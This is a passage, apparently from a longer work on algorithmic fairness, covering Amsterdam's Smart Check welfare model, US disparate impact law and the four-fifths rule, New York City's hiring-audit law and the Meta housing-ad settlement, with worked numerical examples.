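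Cooper criticises research of this kind for a hidden assumption. Researchers say they are only describing what people think, but when they use the results to choose a metric, they assume that people are good judges of what is actually fair. Public opinion could also matter because people are entitled to a say even if their judgement is imperfect. But a survey is a weak way of giving them one, because it may include hardly anyone whom the system will score, and participants may never hear the case for a different answer. In the study by Luo and colleagues, ten of the 26 participants changed their priorities after working with the metrics, which suggests that a quick questionnaire would have recorded opinions that some of them did not hold for long.

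Preference data can reveal what designers have overlooked. A lender that had checked its model only for age and gender bias might learn that many applicants object to the use of telephone numbers. Surveys can also test a politician's claim that the public supports a rule, or help a city anticipate resistance to a policy. But they cannot show that a rule is fair, and majority support does not justify the rule's effects on everyone else.

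### Amsterdam's welfare model

While Amsterdam was still building Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, it tried to involve the people affected. MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative organisation Lighthouse Reports examined the project together, with access to its code and test results. Their story appears as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the statistical analysis as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

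Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after officials used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. In Amsterdam, investigators could demand an applicant's bank statements or visit their home, and more than half of investigations of new applications found nothing wrong. With Smart Check, the city aimed to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of the applications with errors.

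Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. These are the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, where a "wrongly flagged" applicant is one whose application did not need investigation:

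| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. City officials chose the metric in the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because they wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. They argued that the metric in the last row was too narrowly about the model's efficiency.

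With this choice, the city could wrongly flag the same share of each group and still put innocent people in one group at greater risk. The table implies that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigation, according to the city's records. Suppose the city had reached its goal and wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. Those mistakes could only affect people who did not need investigation, who made up about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones. An innocent Dutch applicant would then have about a 28% risk of being flagged, and an innocent non-Dutch applicant about 37%. Wong wants public discussion of questions like whether this is fair.

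### The correction and the pilot

The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Engineers tried to correct this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and they did the opposite among cases that had not. This almost eliminated the gap, but the gap in the last row of the table grew substantially. So did a gap the city had not tried to correct, between full-time parents and other applicants.

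The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports date the pilot to June to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government software, gives April to July. The groups that were more likely to be wrongly flagged changed from one stage to the next:

| | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch | Women |
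| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Model after reweighting | Almost no gap | Men |
| Live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model was also no better than caseworkers at its main task, finding applications that needed investigation, and it flagged more people than the city had intended. Lighthouse Reports think the cut-off was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations, but a low cut-off would not explain why the bias had reversed.

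Chance may partly explain the gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, that probability would be about 3%. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and wanted about 12 more months of testing.

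Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the project instead in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous bias. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### What consultation decided

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented people on welfare, had told the city to stop the Smart Check experiment 20 months earlier. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. The council's feedback persuaded the city to use fewer features and leave out age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the model disproportionate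 because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, which would be about 48 of the 1,600 in the pilot.

The city continued with the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved. Open Research Amsterdam, a website where the city shares its research, lists Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and says that the council "provided valuable input". So the council influenced the model's design but could not decide whether the city should use a model at all.

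The council's objection would apply even if every group had the same error rate, so no choice of fairness metric could have resolved it. Narayanan similarly argues that the debate over COMPAS's racial gap drew attention away from whether courts should jail people for crimes they have not yet committed, a question that would remain if the gap were zero. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

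City officials had a reasonable case too. They wanted the model to catch errors as well as fraud, before overpayments turned into debts. They projected that it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Caseworkers were already investigating many people without good reason. De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported the model, because its members feared another scandal.

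Under Badano's test, the council's objection deserved great weight because its members represented the people whom mistakes would harm. A veto in March 2022 would also have saved much of the money, but the city might then never have learned that its caseworkers were biased. It discovered this only because it needed a standard of comparison for the model. Consultation in 2022 could not have predicted the pilot's results, and was better suited to deciding whether a trial was worth the risks to the people in it.

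An elected body could have made that decision, after hearing from both the Participation Council and the engineers. Instead, city council members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to begin the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. She thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias.

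By Wong's conditions, Amsterdam did well on publicity because it released the model and explained its metric. It also revised its decision when the evidence changed. It did worse at finding reasons that the people most at risk could accept. There is also a gap in its publicity, because the Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists more equal treatment among its advantages.

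After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers. The city had analysed their decisions and found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by the time Pulitzer Center published its story.

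In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), says an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. A new advisory council has since taken over. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) limits it to twelve seats and reserves at least six for welfare clients or representatives of their organisations.

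## Disparate impact, the four-fifths rule and the ban on adjusted test scores

Amsterdam's officials chose a fairness metric for a single model. A legislature writes one rule for thousands of employers, lenders and agencies, and it can regulate gaps between groups without choosing a metric at all. It can make at least four kinds of demand:

- It can demand equal outcomes, so that any gap beyond a set tolerance is unlawful whatever caused it. The training programme, which admits 80% of group A and 20% of group B, would break such a law even if its scores were perfect.
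- It can demand a justification for any large gap. The programme could keep its cut-off if it could prove that the scores serve a legitimate purpose.
- It can demand reasonable care to avoid unjustified gaps, as Colorado did in 2024. The programme would have to test its model and deal with the problems it found, but it would not be liable for harm that reasonable care could not have prevented.
- It can demand only measurement or disclosure, as New York City does with its audits of hiring software. The programme would publish its two selection rates and could then carry on as before.

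American disparate impact law requires a justification for large gaps between groups. Critics say that in practice this works like a requirement of equal outcomes. Whether it does depends on what counts as a large gap and how hard it is to justify one.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Disparate impact law grew out of a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Duke Power employed 95 people there, 14 of them black. Until 1965 it let black employees work only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. When it ended that policy, it required a high school diploma for transfers out of the Labor Department. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests. The pass marks would have excluded about half of all high school graduates.

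These rules applied to everyone, but in the 1960 census 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the same two tests. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, and the company paid two thirds of the cost of high school classes for employees without a diploma.

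In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the black employees. The company had never properly studied whether its requirements were related to the work, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to perform well and win promotions without a diploma. The Court held that Title VII forbids a practice that excludes black applicants and has no demonstrated relation to job performance, whatever the employer intended. It added that Congress had "not commanded that the less qualified be preferred over the better qualified".

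Congress had discussed a stronger rule before it passed the Act. In 1964 an examiner for an Illinois commission ruled that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a black applicant, because its five-minute screening test did not allow for the inequalities that disadvantaged groups faced. Several senators feared that Title VII would outlaw any test on which white candidates did better. The bill's managers assured them that employers could still require job qualifications, and the Senate added a clause protecting professionally developed ability tests. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) reports that the Illinois Supreme Court later found that Myart had passed the test, so the court never ruled on whether the test was fair.

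### The three steps

In 1989 the Supreme Court made these cases harder to win by requiring workers to prove that an employer's justification was inadequate. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, sets out three steps:

1. The person complaining must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
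2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

An unbalanced workforce is therefore not enough to prove a violation. Under another subsection, Title VII does not require an employer to give any group preferential treatment because of an imbalance.

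An applicant must usually identify the particular practice that caused a gap, but if nobody can separate the parts of a decision process for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception might apply to a model that combines a hundred features into one score. The applicant would then not have to prove which feature caused the gap.

Congress did not define "business necessity". Suppose an employer's test predicts performance only slightly better than chance and excludes most of group B. A statistician can measure how well the test predicts and how many people it excludes, but whether the slight improvement in prediction justifies excluding most of a group is a value judgement, which Congress left to agencies and courts.

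### When a balanced result is not a defence

Disparate impact law applies to individual practices, and a selection process may contain several. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency had required candidates for permanent supervisor jobs to pass a written exam before it considered anything else about them. Twenty-six of the 48 black candidates passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%). Four black employees who failed sued, having already done the job provisionally for almost two years.

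About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 black candidates and 35 white candidates from among those who had passed. That was 22.9% of all the black candidates and 13.5% of all the white candidates, including those who had failed. The state argued that it could not have discriminated against black candidates, since they had done better overall.

The Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects "any individual", and that promoting other black candidates did nothing for the four who had failed. If the exam did not measure skills that a supervisor needs, it had denied them a fair chance to compete.

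Justice Powell, dissenting, called it inconsistent to let the four employees use figures about a group to show that the exam was discriminatory, but not let the employer answer with figures about the same group. He predicted that public employers with little money would give up testing or adopt "simple quota hiring".

The majority can reply that the group figures are evidence of a barrier, while the right to compete belongs to each person who faces it. This fits the statute's wording but does not address Powell's prediction about how employers would behave. After *Teal*, equal final outcomes are neither necessary nor sufficient for compliance, because an employer with a large gap can win by showing that its practice is job-related, and an employer with no final gap can lose because of an unjustified step in its selection process.

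An employer that uses a model to reject half of its applicants and then hires a balanced group from the rest could lose in the same way. Powell pointed out in a footnote that employers could avoid this result by combining a test with other factors in a single decision. Software makes this easy because a model can include the test result in an overall score, which leaves no separate pass mark for a rejected applicant to challenge.

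### Where the four-fifths rule came from

Title VII does not define how large a gap must be to count as a disparate impact, so agencies settled on the four-fifths rule. *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009) traces it to a panel of 32 professionals who advised California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971. California published the rule in guidelines the following year, and four federal agencies adopted it in 1978. A fixed ratio was useful because enforcement officials could apply it without statistical training. Nothing in statistics or the text of Title VII supports 80% over 75% or 85%, so the figure is a convention.

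The four-fifths rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for disparate impact. Their *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) calls the rule a "rule of thumb" intended to direct enforcement towards serious discrepancies, not a legal definition of discrimination.

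The agencies warned that the number of applicants could distort the ratio. Suppose the training programme advertises widely in group B and attracts another 1,000 low scorers, all of whom it rejects. B's selection rate drops from 20% to 10% and the ratio from 0.25 to 0.125, although nobody from B has lost a place. If B's original 800 low scorers instead didn't apply because they heard it was futile, the programme would admit every applicant from B and pass the rule, even if its own reputation had deterred them.

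Small samples cause a more serious problem. In the earlier example of a programme that tosses a coin for 20 applicants from each of two groups, the selection rates would fail the four-fifths rule about 46% of the time, even though every applicant has the same chance. With large groups, an employer can pass despite a gap that chance would almost never produce. If it selects 50% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 42% of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, but the gap amounts to 800 people.

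An employer that selects a very small share of applicants can also fail the rule because of a tiny difference. Selection rates of 2% and 1.5% fail it, although they differ by only five people in every thousand. Because the rule compares selection rates rather than rejection rates, an employer can pass while rejecting one group two and a half times as often as another, as in the earlier example with selection rates of 90% and 75%.

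Specialists have long known about these problems. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) found the rule intuitive but full of ambiguities. In *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, Cascio and Aguinis (2001) listed the rule and tests of statistical significance among the topics to reconsider if the agencies ever revised their guidelines. Courts can also look beyond the ratio, and Powell's dissent cites a ruling that a sample of ten was too small to rely on.

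Engineers who borrow the rule may leave out these qualifications. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen criticize researchers in responsible AI for treating one part of the law as the whole. A hiring model may be unlawful even if a fairness tool reports a ratio of 0.85, or lawful at 0.7, because the ratio bears only on the first of the three steps. The later steps concern the employer's justification and the available alternatives.

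### How the training programme could defend itself

Suppose that groups A and B are racial groups and an employer runs the training programme as the way into a skilled job. Its admission rates are 20% and 80%, a ratio of 0.25. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance cannot explain the gap, so the employer would have to justify its cut-off.

The guidelines call this validation and accept three kinds of evidence. An employer can show that scores predict performance, that the test samples the work (as a typing test does for a typist), or that it measures a trait the job needs, such as leadership. The programme would rely on prediction. In both groups, its high scorers succeed 60% of the time and its low scorers 10%, which is a strong defence. A plaintiff could answer that completing the course has little to do with doing the job well, or that supervisors fail to sign off good trainees from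 group B. Both arguments challenge the label, so either could succeed even if the model predicts that label very well.

If the defence succeeds, the plaintiff has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose a cheap practical test, given to all the low scorers, could identify half of those who would succeed, 40 from group B and 10 from group A. The programme could admit them in place of 50 high scorers chosen by lottery, who would on average be 40 people from A and 10 from B. It would then admit 770 people from A and 230 from B, and 620 trainees would succeed instead of 600. The test would be a less discriminatory alternative, and an employer that refused to adopt it could lose the case. But the ratio would rise only from 0.25 to 0.30, so a lawful programme could remain far below four fifths.

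An employer might prefer to avoid the argument by meeting the four-fifths rule. To fill its 1,000 places at a ratio of 0.8, the programme would admit about 556 people from A and 444 from B. If it chose A's trainees by lottery from the high scorers, and took all 200 of B's high scorers and 244 of B's low scorers, about 478 would succeed, 122 fewer than under the single cut-off. Equal selection rates would lead to 150 fewer successes than the single cut-off, so allowing a one-fifth gap results in only 28 more successes than full equality in this example.

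The guidelines explicitly offer this option, since an employer that changes or drops a procedure with an adverse impact no longer has to justify it. Validation can be expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential items that a study of prediction must document, and its 2026 opinion calls the guidelines' approach "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate". An employer with a valid test might still decide that having 122 fewer successful trainees would cost less than a study and a lawsuit. This gives employers a real incentive to equalise outcomes, and the words of the statute do not remove it.

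Requiring employers to justify their tests can also improve selection. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, describes a case that the EEOC settled in 2021. A trucking company had rejected women because of a test it could not show was related to driving, although many of them had already done such work successfully. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, argues that the law gives employers a reason to check whether AI screening tools predict performance.

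Under disparate impact law, employers with a bad test gain from replacing it, but employers with a good test that shows a large gap between groups have a reason to weaken it. Both effects are plausible, and evidence is needed to show which is larger. Cheaper validation would reduce the pressure on employers with good tests without protecting those with bad ones.

### An earlier search for the right metric

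While courts were working out these rules, psychologists were trying to define a fair test mathematically. Robert Guion, who studied employment discrimination, wrote in 1966 that it was largely an ethical matter, but that ethical responsibility "begins with technical competence". Hutchinson and Mitchell trace the ten years of research that followed.

In 1966 Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, called a test biased against a group if the group's members consistently did better than their scores predicted. She compared students' scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, with their grades at three colleges, and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned, so by this definition any bias was in their favour.

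Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test can meet Cleary's standard and still exclude too many capable people from the lower-scoring group. On Thorndike's definition, the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. Other researchers soon added definitions of their own, and some of them are identical to metrics that computer scientists use today. The training programme's single cut-off passes two of the tests below and fails three:

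| Definition | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary (1966) | Success among people with the same score | 60% (high), 10% (low) | 60% (high), 10% (low) |
| Thorndike (1971) | Number admitted for each person who would succeed | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Cole (1973) | Share of potential successes admitted | 96% | 60% |
| Linn (1973) | Success among those admitted | 60% | 60% |
| Petersen and Novick (1976) | False positive and false negative rates | 64% and 4% | 10% and 40% |

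Robert Linn described his definitions to explore the options and did not recommend them. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick did the same with theirs. Thorndike's rule would give the programme's places to 714 people from A and 286 from B, and 557 of the 1,000 would succeed. This is a compromise between the single cut-off and equal selection, but it would still fail the four-fifths rule, because B's selection rate would be 0.4 times A's.

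Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that several of these ideas conflict. He restated them using correlations, which measure how closely two things vary together, with 0 meaning no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Let *g* be the correlation between group and success, and *t* the correlation between test score and success. Each definition then requires a particular correlation between group and test score:

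- Cleary's requires *g* / *t*.
- Thorndike's requires *g*.
- A third definition, close to error-rate parity, requires *g* × *t*.
- A fourth, close to demographic parity, requires 0.

In the training programme, *g* is 0.31 and *t* is 0.52, so the four definitions require correlations of 0.60, 0.31, 0.16 and 0. The actual correlation is 0.60, which meets Cleary's definition. The first three definitions, which divide *g* by *t*, leave it unchanged and multiply it by *t*, agree only if *t* is 1, meaning the test predicts perfectly, or *g* is 0, meaning success is unrelated to group. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions for their own conditions 45 years later. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that some of Darlington's restatements match the other definitions exactly only when the data follow a normal distribution.

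Darlington noted that Thorndike's definition lies midway between two others, but he doubted that this was a reason to adopt it, since "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". He preferred to have policymakers state how much weight they gave to including a disadvantaged group, and to choose the test that best served both accuracy and inclusion, given that weight. Petersen and Novick took a similar position in 1976, warning that rules based on group parity could authorise the discrimination they were meant to correct. They recommended maximising expected benefit and counting the reduction of disadvantage as a benefit. Linn wrote in the same year that values were implicit in the models and that researchers needed to address them explicitly.

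Research on mathematical definitions of test fairness then almost stopped. In 2001, Cole concluded that it had produced no agreed way to tell whether a test was fair and "no broad technical solutions". She added that the profession and the public often held different views of fairness. The proofs were sound and the new definitions were clear, but employers could not use them to decide which definition to adopt.

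Test designers had more lasting success with a narrower problem, finding individual questions that people of equal ability answered correctly at different rates depending on their group. An arithmetic question about golf scores, for example, might be harder for people who have never seen golf, however good they are at arithmetic. Designers still use this method, which lets them remove such a question without deciding what disadvantaged groups are owed. But they usually measure ability by the score on the whole test, so the method can easily miss a bias that affects every question equally.

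### Ranking people within their own racial group

The dispute became practical in 1981, when the US Employment Service changed how it reported scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery. The federal agency used this test to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. Black and Hispanic candidates had lower average scores than white candidates, so referring the highest scorers would have excluded many of them. The agency began to convert each person's score into a percentile within that person's own racial or ethnic group, and gave employers that figure instead of a rank among all candidates. A black candidate at the 70th percentile, for example, had scored better than 70% of black candidates. Hutchinson and Mitchell say that the agency introduced this practice, later called race-norming, "with no public debate".

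Within-group percentiles build demographic parity into the scores. If the training programme ranked each group separately, broke ties by lottery and admitted everyone above the 50th percentile, it would take 500 people from A and 500 from B. An employer could apply what looked like a single cut-off and get equal selection rates.

In 1989 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that the Employment Service continue to adjust scores. Its main argument was that the test predicted job performance imperfectly, and capable people from groups with lower average scores were more likely to be wrongly screened out. The committee therefore favoured adjustments, such as within-group percentiles, that would give equally capable people from different groups roughly the same chance of a referral. Cole's 1973 definition has the same aim. In the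 training programme, this would mean reducing the difference between false negative rates of 40% and 4%.

Anyone with the data could check the committee's technical finding about errors. Its recommendation also required a value judgement, because raising some candidates' scores means passing over others who scored higher on the original scale. A majority candidate who lost a referral could object that two people with the same score had the same predicted performance and should have had the same chance. A capable minority candidate could object that the test had underrated them. There is no way to calculate which complaint should prevail.

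### What Congress decided in 1991

Congress rejected the committee's recommendation. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs for them or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act also wrote the three steps of disparate impact law into Title VII. An employer whose test produces a large gap must therefore be ready to justify the test, but may not close the gap by treating the same score differently for different groups.

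Employers can still replace the test, drop it, lower the cut-off for everyone or recruit more widely, but these options are often less efficient than separate cut-offs. If the training programme has to give everyone with the same score the same chance, it can reach a ratio of 0.8 only by admitting, by lottery, about 59% of high scorers and 41% of low scorers. About 396 trainees would succeed, compared with 478 if it could treat the groups differently and 600 under its original cut-off.

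| | Successes | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 600 | – |
| Ratio of 0.8, with different treatment by group | 478 | 122 |
| Ratio of 0.8, with the same chance for the same score | 396 | 204 |

Under the ban, the employer therefore loses two thirds more by closing this gap. That gives it a stronger reason to defend its scores, which weakens the prediction that disparate impact law will push employers to match selection rates. But it may also lead some employers to drop a useful test to avoid being accused of using a biased one.

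Congress also made no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy. In the earlier example of supervisors who miss a third of group B's successes, multiplying B's scores by 1.5 would make them correct. As worded, the ban would stop an employer from adjusting scores on an employment-related test in this way, even though doing so would help it select better trainees. The employer would have to correct the supervisors' records or find another way of measuring ability. The provision does not define "employment related test", so it is less clear whether the ban covers a model that scores résumés.

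This episode partly supports the view that legislatures can settle disputes that specialists cannot. Psychologists had compared definitions of fairness for a decade without agreeing on one, and the Employment Service then adopted a contested answer on its own authority. Congress debated the matter and gave employers a clear prohibition. Its decision had a public authority that the agency's had lacked, and people who disagreed with it knew whom to hold responsible.

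Congress ruled out one way of meeting several fairness metrics, but it did not choose a metric. It left the size of an unlawful gap to agency guidelines and the meaning of business necessity to the courts. It also did not refute the committee's argument. After 1991, capable candidates from lower-scoring groups were still more likely to be screened out than equally capable candidates from other groups. Lawmakers decided that this did not justify changing anyone's score because of race.

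## Rules that put numbers on automated decisions

Congress let agencies and courts decide how large a gap between groups is unlawful. Some later rules for automated decisions specify a numerical measure, but the measure serves different purposes. New York City requires employers to publish a ratio but doesn't limit it. A settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta capped a gap for a specified share of housing ads. Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a threshold that would trigger further tests. European law bars insurers from using sex to set prices but doesn't limit the gap between men's and women's average premiums.

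### New York City's impact ratio

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it each year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates that they use the software.

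The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. In the training programme, group B's would be 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

Auditors must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined ratios can show a gap that doesn't appear in the separate ones. The programme in the earlier example met demographic parity for both sex and group, but women in A and men in B each have a combined ratio of only 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67.

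Some tools give candidates a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, who worked at the audit firm Holistic AI, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias, and neither could an earlier proposal to compare average scores. An invented case shows the problem:

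| | Upper half of the group | Lower half of the group | Average | Share above the overall median of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (100 people) | 90 | 10 | 50 | 50% |
| Group B (100 people) | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50% |

Both measures show perfect equality, but an employer that interviews everyone who scores above 80 will interview 50 people from A and nobody from B. The city's measure doesn't reflect this gap because it is based on the median, not on the cut-off that decides who gets an interview.

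The city set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.25 and go on using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The penalties, of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, are for failing to audit, publish or notify. According to Wright and colleagues, the law's designers expected disclosure to help job seekers make informed choices and to make employers and vendors want fairer models. The law does not require even roughly equal outcomes, but it might still push employers towards them, because a published ratio below the federal four-fifths guideline could attract a discrimination claim.

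### What employers published

Wright and colleagues studied what job seekers could learn from the law by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the months after it took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software. Others may have decided that theirs is exempt, since the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same model and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Because outsiders can't see that process, they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

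Employers with bad audit results also have a reason not to publish them. A year of maximum daily fines for one violation comes to $547,500, but a federal discrimination case could cost much more, so they might prefer to risk the fine. Published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results, which would help explain why nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8.

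Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. All the low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

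Even the reported ratios are uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the employer doesn't know the sex of another 50 applicants. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%. If it selected them, the rate would be 90 out of 150, or 60%. With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

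The audits also had problems with their data and calculations. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer may post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data when real data are too scarce, but one audit generated its applicants' scores with a random number function, so it didn't test the tool. The law requires auditors to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, which can't produce a ratio above 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one.

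### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

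The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has also become more assertive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

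Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but it would not remove the exemptions or supply the missing data. It also could not show whether the law has reduced discrimination, because no comparable public results exist from before 2023 and most employers have still published nothing. The main lesson so far is that a law requiring public disclosure of a number has to specify who must report it and from what data, even if it leaves people free to decide how large a gap is too large.

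### The Meta settlement

The Justice Department's agreement with Meta set a limit. On 21 June 2022 the department sued the company under the Fair Housing Act over how Facebook delivered housing ads. An advertiser chooses a target audience, but Meta's software decides who in that audience sees the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. The department alleged disparate treatment, because Meta's algorithms relied on traits such as sex and race, and disparate impact, because the ads reached different groups unequally.

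The two sides settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, stopped using one advertising tool for housing and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works:

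1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days.
2. It calculates each group's share of all the ad views, or impressions, that this audience received in those 30 days. These shares are the baseline.
3. Once the ad is running, Meta calculates each group's share of that ad's own impressions.
4. It adds up the differences between the two sets of shares, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total. The settlement calls the result the variance, although statisticians use that word for something else.
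5. If the ad is drifting from its baseline, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid in the automatic auctions that decide which ad a user sees.

If an eligible audience's baseline is 50% men and 50% women, and 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is (10% + 10%) / 2, or 10%. That is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the baseline.

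The metric resembles demographic parity, since it ignores whether the people in each group are likely to want the home. But its baseline is based on ad impressions instead of people. Suppose an audience has 100 men and 100 women, and in the past month each man saw 40 ads and each woman saw 60. The baseline is then 60% women, and an ad that gives women 60% of its impressions has a variance of zero. This baseline makes sense if the aim is to treat housing ads like all other ads, but less so if it is to give each person an equal chance of hearing about a home.

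### Ten per cent of what?

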